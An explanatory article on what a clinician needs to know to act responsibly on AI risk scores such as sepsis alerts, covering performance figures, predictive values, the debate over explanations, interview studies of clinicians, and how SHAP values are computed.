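# How much explanation a human operator needs to use an AI decision responsibly

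## What an operator can know about a model's output

Many organisations run statistical models that estimate what is likely to happen, and a human operator decides what to do about the estimate. The operator may be a doctor, a nurse, a pilot or a control-room worker. In medicine the estimate is often a risk score, which is a number or category for how likely a patient is to have a specified outcome within a specified time. Some of these models have rules too large for anyone to read through. The people who build, buy, regulate and use the models disagree about how much an operator has to understand to act on a score responsibly.

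Hospitals now commonly use such models for sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the patient's own organs, because treatment does more good the earlier it starts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were running the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, as of August 2025.

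An emergency department nurse might open the chart of a 70-year-old man who came in forty minutes ago with a painful hip after a fall, and see an alert giving him a sepsis risk score of 38. His pulse is fast, which pain would also explain, and he has no fever. She can dismiss the alert or call the doctor, who will probably order blood tests and perhaps antibiotics. He may wait hours for treatment if she dismisses the alert and he has an infection. Calling when he has none takes the doctor away from someone sicker and may result in drugs the man does not need.

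*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego. Its alert appears when a nurse opens the chart and lists the model's "top reasons". The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment is already under way, or that she will notify the doctor immediately. Over five months, nurses chose the last answer in more than half of their responses and closed only about 6% of alerts without answering.

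### Six kinds of information

The nurse with the score of 38 could want to know several different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

An operator can know what a model's score refers to. A score of 38 from the Epic model does not mean a 38% chance of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score of 60 does not equate to a 60% risk. "Sepsis" also needs a definition. The target outcome, which is what the developers trained the model to predict, is a set of entries in the hospital record, roughly a culture and antibiotics close together in time, plus signs of failing organs. A patient who was never treated for infection does not count as a case, however ill he was. When Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits, they found 5,832 cases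 of sepsis under one, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third. The time horizon also matters. COMPOSER estimates the risk of sepsis within the next four hours, and an alert about that period calls for a different response from an alert about the whole stay.

She could also ask which inputs the model used. The second Epic model uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication, procedures and earlier use of care. This list is useful mainly because it shows her what the score leaves out. Suppose the man's wife has mentioned that he has been muddled since morning. If that remark exists only in a free-text note or the nurse's memory, the score does not reflect it, and the nurse has a reason for worry to weigh alongside the score. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff views, reports that nurses and doctors counted intuition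 and visible bedside cues as their advantages over an alert system.

A feature attribution lists how much each input contributed to the model's output for a particular patient. SHAP, the most widely used method in clinical prediction, takes the difference between the patient's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs using a rule from game theory. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average risk is 10% and one patient's risk is 15%. Age adds two percentage points, blood pressure adds four, and current medication subtracts one. COMPOSER's "top reasons" are a shorter version of such a list. If the man's pulse were at the top, the nurse could reason that his hip might account for it. However, the contributions reflect associations the model has learned, so a large contribution does not mean that the input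 is a cause of the illness.

The full rule would let the nurse work out the score herself, as clinicians already do with points scores they add up by hand. But the second Epic model is a large collection of decision trees that together use 66 inputs, so its full rule is a computer file that no nurse could apply by hand.

An operator can also know how often alerts like this one have been right. That record comes from validation, which measures a model on people outside its training data, ideally in the hospital that will use it. The nurse sees too few alerts to build a reliable record from her own experience. In San Diego the average nurse received 1.65 alerts a month, or about twenty a year, and earlier testing suggested that only one in five, or about four a year, would be right.

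The last kind of information is a warning about the case in hand, such as missing data or a patient unlike those in the training set. For the man with the hip, this matters most. Epic recommends leaving out scores from the first hour of a visit when no blood count is available, because they vary too much, and he has been in the department for forty minutes. If his blood count is not back, his score of 38 deserves very little weight in either direction. No list of inputs or shares would have shown this. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues found that 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that first hour and without a blood count, so the model had no reliable score for them. COMPOSER, described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021), is designed to give this kind of warning. It marks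 unfamiliar cases and faulty data as "indeterminate" and gives no prediction for them.

A hospital could teach the meaning of the score, the list of inputs, the rule and the record once, in a training session, because they stay the same from one alert to the next, at least until someone updates the model. Attributions and warnings change with every patient, so they have to arrive with the alert. *Questioning the AI* (2020), a study of the questions people ask about AI systems, found a similar split. Questions about outputs and data came up mostly when people were starting to use a system, and the most common question about an output was how best to use it.

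### What people mean by an explanation

In clinical usage, "explanation" mostly refers to one of these six, the weighting of inputs for one patient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, reviewed 22 studies of what health professionals want from medical AI and found that they mainly emphasised which features mattered in the individual case. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on COMPOSER, treats showing the top features beside the score as an essential step towards meeting clinicians' need for explainability. Technical usage is similar. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call feature attribution the field's predominant approach and complain that the field uses "explanation" indiscriminately.

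The review by Liu and colleagues is good evidence of what clinicians ask for but weaker evidence of what they need. Most of the studies were qualitative, and the review set out to learn what makes clinicians accept and use a system, not whether it improves their decisions. *Clinical XAI* (2026), a tutorial on explanation methods in medicine, reports that only a minority of papers involve clinicians in validation.

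The literature distinguishes "global" explanations, which describe how a model behaves across all patients, from "local" explanations, which concern a single patient's score. A nurse might learn from a global explanation that blood pressure carries great weight in general, and from a local one that it hardly affected the score of a particular man whose blood pressure is normal.

The other distinction is where the account comes from. An interpretable model is one whose whole rule a person can read and apply, such as a short decision tree or a points score. The rule is the account of both the model and each output, and it cannot misdescribe the calculation because it is the calculation. For a more complex model, developers add an explanation afterwards by running a second procedure, such as SHAP, on the finished model. One way to do this is to change the inputs and see how the score changes.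 The second procedure can itself go wrong, so an explanation may be misleading even when the score is correct, or accurate when the score is wrong. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. The nurse cannot tell from the screen whether the reasons she sees are faithful.

### Reading the record of performance

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the department and 50 of them have sepsis. The model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of patients with sepsis. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of patients without sepsis unflagged.

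| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No sepsis | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alerts, 40 are correct, or about 30%. This share, the positive predictive value, is the figure a nurse needs when facing an alert. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are free of sepsis, here 855 of 865, or about 99%.

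People are surprised that only 30% of alerts are right when a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by nineteen to one, so a 10% error rate among them produces more false alerts than there are true ones. If only 20 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, the same model would flag 16 of them and 98 others, and 14% of its alerts would be right. The predictive value therefore depends on where the model is used as well as on the model itself. In the four American health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, with the cut-off set in each to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged hospital visits involved sepsis. That cut-off was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a patient with a score of 30 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

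A model's measured accuracy also depends on what the evaluators count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed the same Epic model's scores in two ways at three Boston-area hospitals. When they counted each hospital stay once, 14.5% of alerts were right. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the figure fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. A nurse who has heard only the first figure may conclude that the system is broken when the share of correct alerts she sees is closer to the second.

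Two further measures appear in almost every validation study. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely estimated risk matches observed risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with an estimated risk of 20% go on to have the outcome. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which dividing all of a model's risk estimates by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged but makes patients at very high risk appear safe.

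How many false alarms are too many depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so it can't be determined from these figures alone. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model for ovarian tumours with a common cut-off of 10% risk of cancer. Surgeons who use that cut-off accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient needed. An unnecessary call to a doctor does far less harm than an unnecessary operation, so by that standard two or three false alerts for each correct one seem tolerable, provided the calls do not crowd out other work.

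### Responsible use

An operator uses a model responsibly if she accepts its outputs when they are right, rejects them when they are wrong, and can answer for the decision either way. Researchers study the first two as "appropriate reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, adopt an existing definition of it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Answering for the decision is a professional and legal matter. In the review of sepsis care, clinical staff held the person giving care finally responsible, not the alert.

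An alert can be wrong about a patient even when the model is working correctly, since seven in ten patients with a well-calibrated risk of 30% will never develop the condition. The nurse has to use whatever she can see that isn't in the model's data to judge whether this man is more likely one of the 40 or one of the 95.

She can over-rely on the system by following a wrong output or under-rely on it by rejecting a right one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter test that starts from what the person thought before seeing the advice. On that test, a nurse over-relies if she had correctly judged that the man was only in pain and then changed her mind because of a false alert. She under-relies if she had missed a real infection and kept to her view despite a correct alert. The stricter test separates the influence of the advice from mere agreement with it. Most of the experiments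 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed (20 of 22) could apply it because they asked for a decision before showing the advice. Hospital logs rarely contain enough information to apply the test. When a nurse in San Diego clicked that she would notify the doctor, the system recorded her response but not whether she had already planned to do so before the alert.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The second error could affect the ten patients in the table who have sepsis but no alert. A nurse who has come to rely on the system may check them less carefully than she would have without it.

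Studies of explanations often measure trust, but a rise in trust does not show that operators are making better decisions. Trust is an attitude towards the system, whereas reliance is what the operator does in each case. Suppose that 40 of 135 alerts are for patients with sepsis, and that nurses act on half of the alerts, choosing them no better than chance. They respond to about 20 patients with sepsis and 47 without. A new display then raises their trust until they act on every alert, so they respond to all 40 patients with sepsis and all 95 without. More patients with sepsis get early care and more patients without it get needless tests, but the share of right responses is still about 30%. The hospital could have had the same result by ordering nurses to act on every alert. A display that helped nurses distinguish the cases might lead them to respond to 36 of the 40 patients with sepsis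 and only 40 of the 95 without. Nearly half of their responses would then be right, even if their trust in the system had not risen.

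## The view that proven performance is enough

Some philosophers and medical researchers hold that an operator knows enough to use a model if she knows how often it is right and for which patients. On this view, the nurse with the score of 38 needs to know what the score means, how accurate the model has been and any warning about the current case, but she does not need to know the weights or the rule.

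The philosopher Alex London defended this view in 2019 with examples from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients got better justified both uses. London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more breast tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials eventually showed that they were wrong. He thinks doctors understand the body far less well than engineers understand bridges, so evidence that a treatment works deserves more confidence than a plausible theory of why it should.

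He also points out that doctors' own judgement is opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for someone older and sicker than the patients in the trial often cannot say exactly what she relied on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Researchers can at least measure a model's accuracy and improve it. Rejecting a more accurate model because nobody can explain it will leave some patients worse off.

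One weakness in the comparison with drugs is that a drug trial compares outcomes for patients who do and do not receive the drug, while most validation studies only check whether a model's predictions come true. A sepsis model could pass that test without helping any patients, for instance if it flagged only those whom doctors were already treating. By the standard of London's examples, proving that an alert works would require a trial in which patients did better because of it.

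Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar position using the theory of knowledge. Suppose a model classifies a mole as melanoma, and a second algorithm, added to explain the first, produces a heat map highlighting the mole's edge. The doctor believes the heat map shows what the model did, but she has no good reason to, because the second algorithm is as opaque to her as the first. Durán and Jongsma therefore look outside the model for grounds to trust it, in evidence that it reliably gives correct results, an approach they call "computational reliabilism".

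Their objection applies to explanations that a second algorithm adds to a finished model, not to a points score, which needs no such algorithm. Even for heat maps, if researchers tested a method and found that it usually described the model correctly, a doctor would have the same kind of reason to believe the map as to believe the diagnosis. So the argument seems to show that explanations need validation too, not that they are useless.

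Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot confirm that a model's output is right for a single patient, and that thorough validation is a more direct source of assurance. If a fast pulse is the top reason listed for the man with the painful hip, it will be listed whether the cause is pain or infection. The list may describe the model accurately and still not help the nurse tell which it is.

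Durán and Jongsma think that reliability gives a doctor a reason to believe the result, but that she must still work out which action is best for the patient. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of their arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear, starting with this gap between believing a result and acting on it. A later review of the arguments on both sides, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The view that proven performance is enough is therefore most plausible where a person makes the decision.

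### Clinicians who used a model they did not understand

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital in the north-eastern United States. All had used TREWS, a machine-learning alert for sepsis, for at least six months. TREWS had learned patterns of risk from past patients' histories and measurements. None of the interviewees fully understood the model, and most could not say how its logic differed from that of the rule-based alert it had replaced. Some wrongly thought that, like the old alert, it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds.

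The TREWS screen listed the inputs and starred the most important ones. The developers chose these by replacing each of the patient's values with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changed. Clinicians had little time for this display and did not think that understanding the logic in an individual case would change their decision.

They relied instead on having watched the system with different kinds of patients, and on recommendations from colleagues or heads of department. Some had read about its validation, and one emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the doctor's own. Personal experience is probably the least reliable of these sources where alerts are few. If 30% of alerts are right, the first five will all be wrong for about one nurse in six.

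The clinicians also examined the patient. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers had made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so there was usually something to verify at the bedside. The interviews are therefore weaker evidence that proven performance is enough than they first appear, since these clinicians could manage without an explanation partly because they could check the answer. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, the clinicians mentioned clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

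Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, whereas Henry and colleagues put the usual response rate for such systems at 6% to 45%. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and the system's sensitivity was 82%. These figures show that staff engaged with the alerts, but not how well they told correct alerts from false ones.

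The study has a commercial link to the product. Its author affiliations include Bayesian Health, and its last author, Suchi Saria, is the company's founder and chief executive. In May 2026 the company became the first to receive clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for an AI system that continuously monitors patients for sepsis, according to *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* in MedCity News. The article does not mention TREWS, but it traces the product's evidence to studies in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, where the main TREWS results appeared. Saria told the outlet that clearance is "only the floor", because a tool that does not change what clinicians do will not change outcomes.

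*The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) mentions a much lower figure, a positive predictive value below 12% for a continuously running sepsis alert, and its references point to TREWS and the Bayesian Health device. Watson and several co-authors work for Prenosis, which makes a rival test. An operator who heard "38%" from one company and "under 12%" from the other would need to know what each had counted before she could use either number.

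Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system used at Duke University Hospital, gives no explanation for its scores. Specially trained nurses watched the scores from elsewhere in the hospital and phoned the emergency doctors about high-risk patients. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight of these nurses and seven of the doctors. The nurses came to trust the model as they saw it get cases right and as the project team showed them results. The doctors trusted it less, and some said they needed to know how and why it had made a prediction. They asked the nurses, who could not tell them. The difference in trust may be partly because the doctors received the scores second-hand and had to decide on treatment.

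One of the Duke doctors noticed that a call from Sepsis Watch followed within the hour whenever the doctor ordered blood cultures. The doctor concluded from this that the cultures weighed heavily in the algorithm, and that the call merely reflected a suspicion of infection the doctor already had. Such an alert would count as a success in a validation study if the patient had sepsis, although the doctor learned nothing new from it.

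### Acting on a record alone

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a Prenosis test that the FDA authorised in April 2024, shows how much an operator can do with performance figures. A doctor orders it for a patient with a suspected infection, and a model uses up to 22 inputs to place the patient in one of four risk categories. In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024) tested it on 698 patients at hospitals not involved in its development. Prenosis staff also led that study.

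Each category's likelihood ratio is the share of patients with sepsis who score in that category divided by the share of patients without sepsis who do. The "very high" category included 23 of the 151 patients with sepsis (15.2%) and 10 of the 547 without (1.8%), which gives a ratio of 8.3.

To use the ratio, a doctor starts with her own estimate of the risk, converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 8.3 gives odds of 2.075, and dividing 2.075 by 3.075 gives a probability of 67%. The table shows the result for three starting estimates.

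| Category | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 3% | 11% | 33% |
| High | 2.1 | 10% | 34% | 68% |
| Very high | 8.3 | 30% | 67% | 89% |

A doctor who thought a patient had a 20% chance of sepsis could reasonably look for another diagnosis after a "low" result and start treatment after a "very high" one. She would not need to know how the model works. Bhargava and colleagues intend the score for this kind of use, alongside clinical assessment and other tests.

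The figures are imprecise because only 33 patients scored "very high". The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 4.1 to 17.1, so a starting estimate of 20% could plausibly rise to anywhere from 51% to 81%. The ratios also come from patients whose doctors had ordered a blood culture, so they aren't reliable for the man with the painful hip unless somebody suspects an infection.

A deeper problem for the view is that the multiplication assumes the doctor's starting estimate and the score rest on separate evidence. Suppose she puts a patient at 50% because he is breathing fast and his blood pressure is low. Respiratory rate and blood pressure are among the inputs with the most influence on the ImmunoScore. If he then scores "high" and she moves to 68%, she has counted the same two signs twice. A starting estimate of 20% is safer, because it is close to the 22% of the whole validation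 group who had sepsis. To adjust that average using her own judgement, she has to know which signs the score has already used, and she can't learn that from a performance record.

### What operators ask for, and whether it helps

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. They asked mainly about evidence and scope, including where the patients in the training data came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out. One clinician imagined a model that did not apply in pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30, and thought doctors would easily forget such a limit in daily practice.

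The clinicians found the AUC hard to use and preferred sensitivity, specificity and counts of false positives at the threshold where they would have to make a decision. They also wanted to know when a model was good enough to rely on, and they asked for specific warnings about misuse. Mingels gives the example of INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have finished curative treatment. Others used it to guide the choice of first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. A clear statement of which patients the tool was for, unlike an accuracy figure, might have prevented that mistake.

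Some of the AI experts wanted software to block predictions for patients outside a model's scope, but some clinicians wanted to judge for themselves whether a model applied, since a fit 72-year-old may be similar to younger patients despite being over an age limit. All eight clinicians worked in specialist or academic centres, and the interviews did not test whether what they wanted would improve their decisions.

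Two studies from 2026 address that question, with results that are not very encouraging. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify images of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was wrong for 10 of the 60 samples, all of which had the same mix of dark and light cells. On those samples, students told that 20% of the advice was wrong made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told that 80% was correct and 29% for those told nothing. Only the difference between the "20% wrong" group and the group told nothing was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted trials.

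In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors. A third experiment, with 243 adults, repeated the warning and added a group who worked without AI. While the AI was on, people with the warning repeated its errors on 32% of the affected samples and people without the warning on 35%, a difference that was not significant. People without AI made errors on 4% of those samples.

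Vicente and Matute also asked the students in the first experiment to guess how often the AI had been wrong. The uninformed group's average guess of 22% was the closest to the true figure of 17%, yet they had followed more of the bad advice than any other group. They had a fair idea of the error rate but did not apply it to the samples the AI got wrong. Telling them that the AI misjudged one particular mix of cells would presumably have helped them more than giving them any percentage.

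Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a more specific disclosure. They asked 418 British adults to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some participants first learned that a small change to a photograph, such as a rotation or a blur, could greatly alter the result. This had small and inconsistent effects on how well their trust matched the AI's accuracy, and the match did not improve as they saw more cases. The researchers concluded that the cases people happened to see mattered more than what they learned beforehand. But that conclusion depends on the measure, because in the plain trust ratings the two accounted for similar shares of the variation, about 6% and 5%. Participants rated their trust and made no treatment decisions. Neither study tested clinicians, who might make better use of such information.

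### Exceptional patients and outdated records

A performance record describes results across a group, but the operator has to decide about one patient. In the ImmunoScore validation, 7 of the 232 patients in the "low" category had sepsis. The record was accurate but would still have given false reassurance about those seven. Researchers can break the record down further, for example by age or kidney disease, but each subgroup would have fewer patients, and the "very high" category already has only 33.

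Defenders of the view can answer that every medical test has this limitation, since a doctor who sends a patient home after a normal scan also relies on an average. That is fair, but good doctors know when to distrust a normal result. Steroids, for instance, can suppress fever and lower C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. Both are inputs to the ImmunoScore, so a doctor whose patient takes steroids has reason to doubt a "low" result, but she can only recognize this if she knows the score's inputs.

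Records also go out of date. Watson and colleagues applied the unchanged ImmunoScore to 6,027 patients at seven hospitals. Its AUC for sepsis was 0.82 in both 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, but ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 between hospitals. The sepsis rates within the risk categories changed more. In this group, 8% of "low" patients had sepsis, compared with 3% in the earlier validation, probably partly because sepsis was more common overall (35% of patients, compared with 22%). The earlier study also identified cases by expert review, while this one used an automated rule. A doctor who had learned that "low" meant 3% would have underestimated the risk by more than half.

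A change in practice can have the same effect within one hospital. Suppose doctors start ordering blood cultures more freely, and the share of tested patients with sepsis falls from 22% to 11%. If the likelihood ratios stay the same, the risk for a patient who scores "high" drops from about 37% to about 21%, but the screen would look the same.

Defenders of this view respond to this problem with local validation and continued monitoring. A hospital can run a model on its own patients before anyone sees the alerts, compare the predictions with what happened, and repeat the comparison periodically. Outside tests do find failures. An independent study in 2021 measured an AUC of only 0.63 for the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. According to MedCity News, Bayesian Health set up a programme to monitor its product after release as part of its work with the FDA.

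Monitoring is slow in a small hospital. If 30 of the first 100 alerts are right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, so a real decline could go unnoticed for months. Acting on alerts also makes the count less accurate. When a nurse responds to an alert and early antibiotics prevent organ failure, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the hospital then records a life-saving alert as false.

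A nurse on a shift cannot do these jobs, so she depends on the hospital having done them recently and told her the result. But the hospital may not be allowed to fix what it finds. Bhargava and colleagues note that the ImmunoScore's FDA authorisation does not allow local calibration. A hospital where 8% of "low" patients turn out to have sepsis can't adjust the score, so it has to teach its staff that "low" means an 8% chance of sepsis there.

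## The view that the main inputs behind an output are enough

The doctor whose patient was taking steroids could doubt a "low" ImmunoScore only because she knew which inputs the score used. Many clinicians and developers think an operator most needs this kind of knowledge, shortened to fit on an alert. They think the nurse needs to see which inputs contributed most to this patient's score, but does not need to follow the whole rule or read a validation study at the bedside. She can then compare those inputs with the patient, notice an entry that looks wrong and decide what to examine next.

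Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) gave an early statement of the view in *What Clinicians Want*. They interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, half of them still in training. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who looked well but had a high-risk score. In both cases the output contradicts the clinician's judgment, which is when a list of inputs should be most useful.

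The clinicians repeatedly said they needed to know which inputs were driving the output so that they could compare it with their own judgement. All of them thought this essential for deciding whether to order more tests, go back to the bedside or intervene. In the emergency department, where time is short, a list of the main inputs would direct them to particular features of the patient. One junior intensive care clinician said that a score without an explanation would still count in a decision, but would carry less weight than one the clinician understood. This supports showing the list only if clinicians give the extra weight mostly to scores that are correct.

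These clinicians did not think the list was enough. They also wanted to know how certain the model was about each prediction, what information it had left out, such as part of a patient's history, and how the patient had changed over time. They expected to keep using a tool only if they saw it succeed with their own patients. Some important inputs are also not worth showing. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that highlighting a patient's age does not help if the next step would be the same at any age. Most of the ten clinicians already knew something of machine-learning research, and they were describing what they expected to help rather than what had helped them.

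### Wrong entries and borrowed opinions

A sample screen for the Sepsis ImmunoScore shows how a list of inputs might expose a bad entry. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a web page that reproduces the FDA's summary of the test, includes the screen for a patient with a score of 92, in the "very high" category. The first item under "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" is a breathing rate of 63 a minute. A resting adult normally takes about 12 to 20. This rate could mean the patient is desperately ill, but it could also be a typing error for 36. The screen also gives the time of each measurement, and the breathing rate was taken more than four hours before the blood pressure listed below it.

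A nurse who sees this can count the patient's breaths again in a minute. Without the list, she would have to look through 22 inputs without knowing which mattered. Software might not catch the error, because the summary gives 0 to 70 as the acceptable range for breathing rate, and a simple range check would let 63 through.

The list is less useful for exposing mistakes that make a patient look well. If someone enters a normal blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is dangerously low, the score falls, and if the system only raises alerts, the nurse may never see a list. The FDA's summary also cautions that a clinically abnormal value may make only a small contribution because other inputs contribute more, so an input's low place on the list doesn't mean its value is normal.

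A list of the main inputs can also show an operator that a score partly repeats her own opinion. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (Brown, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for three Mayo Clinic emergency departments that predicts, when a patient arrives, whether the hospital will admit him. The most influential of its 23 inputs is the urgency level that staff assign at triage. If a nurse rates a patient as urgent and then sees a high predicted chance of admission, the prediction is not an independent second opinion, because it is based partly on her rating. She can see this if the urgency level is at the top of the list.

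A list of the main inputs partly solves the problem of double counting that a performance record leaves open. If a doctor sees that the inputs at the top of the list are the signs she based her own estimate on, she knows that the score adds less than it seems to, though not how much less. Brown and colleagues offer their displays as a step towards clinicians' trust, but they did not test them on clinicians.

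### Heart specialists and a SHAP chart

The fullest recent account of how clinicians react to these lists comes from Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. They interviewed 15 German health professionals who treat heart failure, 12 of them cardiologists, about a prototype that uses seven blood values to warn that a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. Everyone saw the same patient's prediction with three explanations: a bar chart of SHAP values, a table of changes in the blood values that would alter the prediction, and a short rule that mentioned only two of the values.

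Twelve of the 15 specialists ranked the SHAP chart first. Ten said it agreed with their own clinical reasoning. One cardiologist would have guessed that NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain, would matter most, and the chart showed that it did. Another would have used the chart to help choose doses and to investigate possible anaemia or iron deficiency, which is the kind of "what to examine next" that supporters of the view have in mind. The rule with two values did badly because most of the specialists felt they already knew what it showed.

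Several participants also wanted the chart to show normal ranges, and some wanted trends. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold rise would prompt an immediate call to the patient. Seven of the 15 were unsure at some point what the chart meant, and one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation usually cleared up the confusion, and few asked in detail what the values measured.

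It is unclear how much the agreement with clinical reasoning is worth. A model of worsening heart failure will probably put NT-proBNP near the top for many patients, including some whose scores are wrong, and a cardiologist who expects to see it there may feel reassured whether or not the score is right. Haas and colleagues cite warnings from earlier research that SHAP can give a false sense of understanding and reinforce existing beliefs. Their own participants each saw one patient and made no decisions, and the study did not measure whether anyone could detect an error. The study is good evidence that specialists like this kind of chart and can see uses for it.

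### How SHAP divides a score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which replaces a complex model with a much simpler one that matches its output for one patient. The simpler model adds a starting value and one number for each input.

The starting value, or baseline, is the output one would predict knowing nothing about the patient, which for the ImmunoScore is the average score in the training data. The method then adds the patient's inputs one at a time. Suppose the baseline is 20, and the predicted score rises to 24 once the patient's age is known and to 35 once his blood pressure is also known. In that order, age gets 4 points and blood pressure gets 11. The process continues until every input is known and the predicted score equals the patient's actual score.

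The trouble is that the order can matter. Blood pressure might have added 14 points if it had come before age, since the effect of one input often depends on the values of others. SHAP deals with this by going through every possible order and giving each input the average of the changes it made. The formula for the share of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

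- φᵢ (the Greek letter phi) is the share that input *i* receives.
- S is a group of inputs that does not include *i*. It may be empty.
- Σ means that one works out the expression for every such group and adds the results.
- n is the total number of inputs, and s is the number in the group S.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. By convention 0! is 1.
- v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known, and v(S and i) is the average output when *i* is known too.

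The second bracket is the change that *i* makes when it joins the group. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. There are s! ways to arrange the inputs before it, (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and n! orders altogether.

The baseline and the shares always add up to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and combine it with two more conditions. The first is that a missing input gets no share. The second is that an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. They prove that only one way of dividing the output into a baseline and shares meets all three conditions, and SHAP is based on it. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP to an arbitrary division. But the conditions concern how to divide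 credit consistently, and none of them requires a share to equal the amount the output would have changed if the input had been different.

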